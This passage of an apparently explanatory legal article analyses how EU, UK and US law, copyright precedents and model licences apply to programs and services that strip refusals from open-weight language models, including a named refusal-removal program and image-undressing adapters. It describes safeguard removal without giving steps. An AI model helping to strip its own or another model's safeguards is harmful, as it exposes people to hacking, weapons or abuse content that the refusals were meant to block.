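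The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The harm can be death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost personal data. Humiliation from being in a deepfake would not qualify unless it caused a medically recognised psychological condition.

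The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. That probably protects Weidmann, who gives his refusal-removal program away, and the researchers behind LlamaFactory. The exclusion doesn't cover a hosted fine-tuning service that charges customers. Unsloth's position is less clear, because Studio is free but a company makes it. A court would have to look at how the company benefits, such as whether it sells related services or collects personal data in return.

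A claimant would still have to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider a product's instructions and warnings when deciding this. Suppose a school trains a chatbot with a commercial tool, the training weakens the chatbot's refusals, and a pupil is injured after following its advice. The pupil's family could argue that the tool was defective because it gave no warning. They would probably do better to sue whoever supplied the chatbot, since under the directive anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. If a school built the chatbot for its own pupils, a court might first have to decide whether the school had acted commercially.

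Claims over the deliberate removal of safeguards would be much weaker. A program that removes refusals does what its users expect, so a victim would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect something else.

### Britain's offences for makers of image generators

British law comes closest to regulating toolmakers directly. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section was not yet in force on 28 July 2026.

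A similar offence for intimate images of adults has been in force since 29 June. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who makes, adapts or supplies a generator of fake intimate images can go to prison for up to three years. It is enough that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the generator was for making such images, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove what the maker intended. Makers have a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the generator without the consent of the person shown.

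In both offences a "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". That wording covers an adapter or a set of weights much more clearly than the EU's "AI system" does. It also covers things that help to create the images, which could in theory include training software. But a general trainer like Unsloth Studio isn't made for this use, and few reasonable people would think it was. A version with defaults and instructions for undressing classmates would more likely be covered.

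Hosts can avoid liability under both sections if they didn't know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once they found out. Researchers who test image models for child abuse material risk possessing an illegal generator. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers can authorise organisations to do this testing, for example to find out what a model can do.

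Neither section applies to a text model that helps people to hack or build weapons, but the older Computer Misuse Act 1990 may cover hacking. Since 2008 the Act has made it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. EU countries must punish people who intentionally supply programs designed mainly for hacking. These laws would fit someone who published an altered model and advertised it for ransomware, but they fit Weidmann's program poorly because most of what it produces has nothing to do with hacking.

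### What American law leaves open

No US federal law requires AI developers to build in particular safeguards, 商傳媒 reported in September. It also reported that the Trump administration had set up a voluntary framework in August for safety checks before release, but that the framework excluded open models. Since developers have no federal duty to build in refusals, it is hard to see how federal law could punish someone merely for removing them.

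State laws mostly don't cover toolmakers or people who alter models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law appears to prohibit users from altering a model or toolmakers from helping them. Most state laws on sexual deepfakes are aimed at people who create or share the images.

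General criminal law still applies, but liability usually depends on what the supplier intended or knew. A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb while intending it to be used in a violent crime, or knowing that the pupil plans to use it in one. Uploading an altered model for anyone to download wouldn't normally meet that test. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court also took a narrow view of what it means to help terrorists. Victims of an Islamic State attack had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Makers of general training tools could rely on the same reasoning.

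Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects hosts by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect them from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It applies to the images, so a victim can't use it to remove the adapter that made them.

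### Sony and Grokster

Two copyright cases are the usual analogy for tools with both good and bad uses. In Sony v. Universal (1984), film studios argued that Sony, which made an early home video recorder called the Betamax, was responsible when its customers taped programmes without permission. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, above all taping a programme to watch later. Sony knew that some customers would break the law, but the majority didn't think this general knowledge was enough to make it liable.

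MGM v. Grokster (2005) concerned file-sharing programs that people mostly used to copy music and films. The programs also had lawful uses, but the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of encouraging infringement. The companies had sought former users of Napster, a service known for illegal copying, and their advertising income grew as more people used the software. They also hadn't tried to develop filters, but the Court said that wouldn't be enough by itself to make them liable.

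In March 2026 the Court narrowed liability further in Cox v. Sony Music. It held that an internet provider was not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing copyright. A claimant must show that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

By analogy, LlamaFactory and Unsloth Studio are safe because nearly all the uses people advertise for them are lawful. Weidmann's program also has lawful uses, including security testing and fiction, and he promotes it as a way to avoid censorship. Someone who tells buyers that an altered model writes working ransomware looks much more like Grokster.

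The analogy is imperfect, though, because Grokster's users broke the law by using the program for what it did best. Removing a model's refusals is usually legal, and any crime comes later, if at all. To hold a toolmaker liable, a court would have to connect the program to that later crime, which courts in the copyright cases didn't have to do. Those cases also don't bind a court deciding a case about injury or terrorism.

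### A ban on circumvention tools

Legislators who wanted to restrict refusal-removal programs could copy another part of copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the supply of tools for breaking digital locks on films, music and software. The ban applies to a tool if its maker designed it primarily to break the locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if its supplier markets it for breaking them.

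The Act probably doesn't cover refusals. It protects locks that control access to a copyrighted work or prevent copying, and a developer that publishes a model's weights has already given everyone access. But a law with the same structure for AI safeguards would cover Weidmann's program under the first test, because he designed it to remove refusals. It wouldn't cover general training tools unless someone marketed them for removing refusals.

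The first of two main objections to a ban is free expression, because American courts have held that computer code can be speech. In Universal v. Corley (2001), a magazine's website had published a program that unlocked DVDs. A federal appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld the ban on it, reasoning that the law targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. That ruling helps supporters of a ban. Opponents could reply that a ban on removing refusals would be more like censorship, because a refusal limits what a person may learn, while a lock on a DVD protects someone's property.

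The other concern is the effect on research. In 2001 the music industry warned the computer scientist Edward Felten that he might face legal action if he presented a paper on weaknesses in its digital watermarks. He withdrew the paper and presented it only after going to court. A similar law for AI could have put Arditi and colleagues at risk for explaining how refusals work. The 1998 Act has only narrow exceptions for encryption research and security testing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a new one for researchers who test AI models for bias and other faults. It found that the obstacles they described came mostly from sources other than the Act, such as companies' terms of service.

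A ban could reduce the second problem by covering only finished programs, not papers or tests. It could also apply only to models above a certain level of dangerous capability. Even so, copies of the existing programs would keep circulating, as the DVD program did.

### What licences forbid

Some developers use licence terms to forbid the removal of a model's safeguards. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 bans users from deliberately removing safety measures. Google's terms for Gemma 3 prohibited attempts to get around safety filters, but Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such rule. Weidmann therefore doesn't seem to have broken Gemma 4's licence by altering the model.

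Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 expressly allows fine-tuning and derivative works, according to Blanco. It adds one condition to an otherwise standard text: a company that sells access to the model must pass a Z.AI security review if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. The start-up Abliteration is presumably far smaller, so it can sell an altered GLM-5.3 without a review. The licence for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash doesn't include this condition.

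No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals, and altered copies of Llama models are easy to find on Hugging Face. Lawsuits would be difficult because many of the people involved are anonymous and a developer would struggle to prove what it had lost. Copyright also may not protect weights, because a computer calculates them. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party without agreeing to any terms. Developers could still use their licences to ask hosts to take altered copies down, which costs far less than a lawsuit.

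### Which test catches which tool

Most of these laws use some combination of four tests: what the tool is for, what its supplier knows, what the supplier can still control, and whether the supplier operates as a business.

| Supplier | Purpose | Knowledge | Control | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a general training library | Lawful | Some users will misuse it | None after download | Usually none |
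| Maker of a graphical trainer | Lawful | Some users will misuse it | Default settings and warnings | Depends on the maker |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | Lawful | Can inspect customers' data | Strong | Yes |
| Maker of a refusal-removal program | Disputed | Some users will misuse it | None after download | None if it is free |
| Seller of access to an altered model | Disputed | Can see requests if it keeps records | Strong | Yes |
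| Maker of an adapter for undressing people | Unlawful in the UK and probably the EU | Knows what it is for | None over copies | Varies |
| Host | Lawful | Knows once someone reports a model | Strong over its own copies | Usually |

A legal test based on purpose can distinguish a program made to remove refusals from a general training tool, but suppliers can describe their products as they like. The British offence handles this problem best because it depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances. Whether a supplier is commercial is a poor guide to danger, since a test based on it would exempt a free program used by thousands of people and cover a small company whose paying customers may be harmless. Tests based on what a supplier knows and controls apply mostly to hosts and online services, which are also best able to prevent harm.

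Courts have yet to decide whether a report that a model no longer refuses harmful requests gives its host enough knowledge to be liable, or whether the host must know of a particular crime. Under the British offences, it is enough to know that a file is an image generator of the banned kind. A general warning about an altered text model probably doesn't give the host enough knowledge, because such models are usually legal to possess.

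Another question is whether Section 230 protects a company that runs an altered model rather than only storing it. The person who uploaded the model doesn't write its answers the way a forum user writes a post. If a court decides that the company helped create those answers, the company would lose that protection for models it runs but could keep it for models it only stores. Such a ruling would matter most for models too large to run at home, like GLM-5.3.
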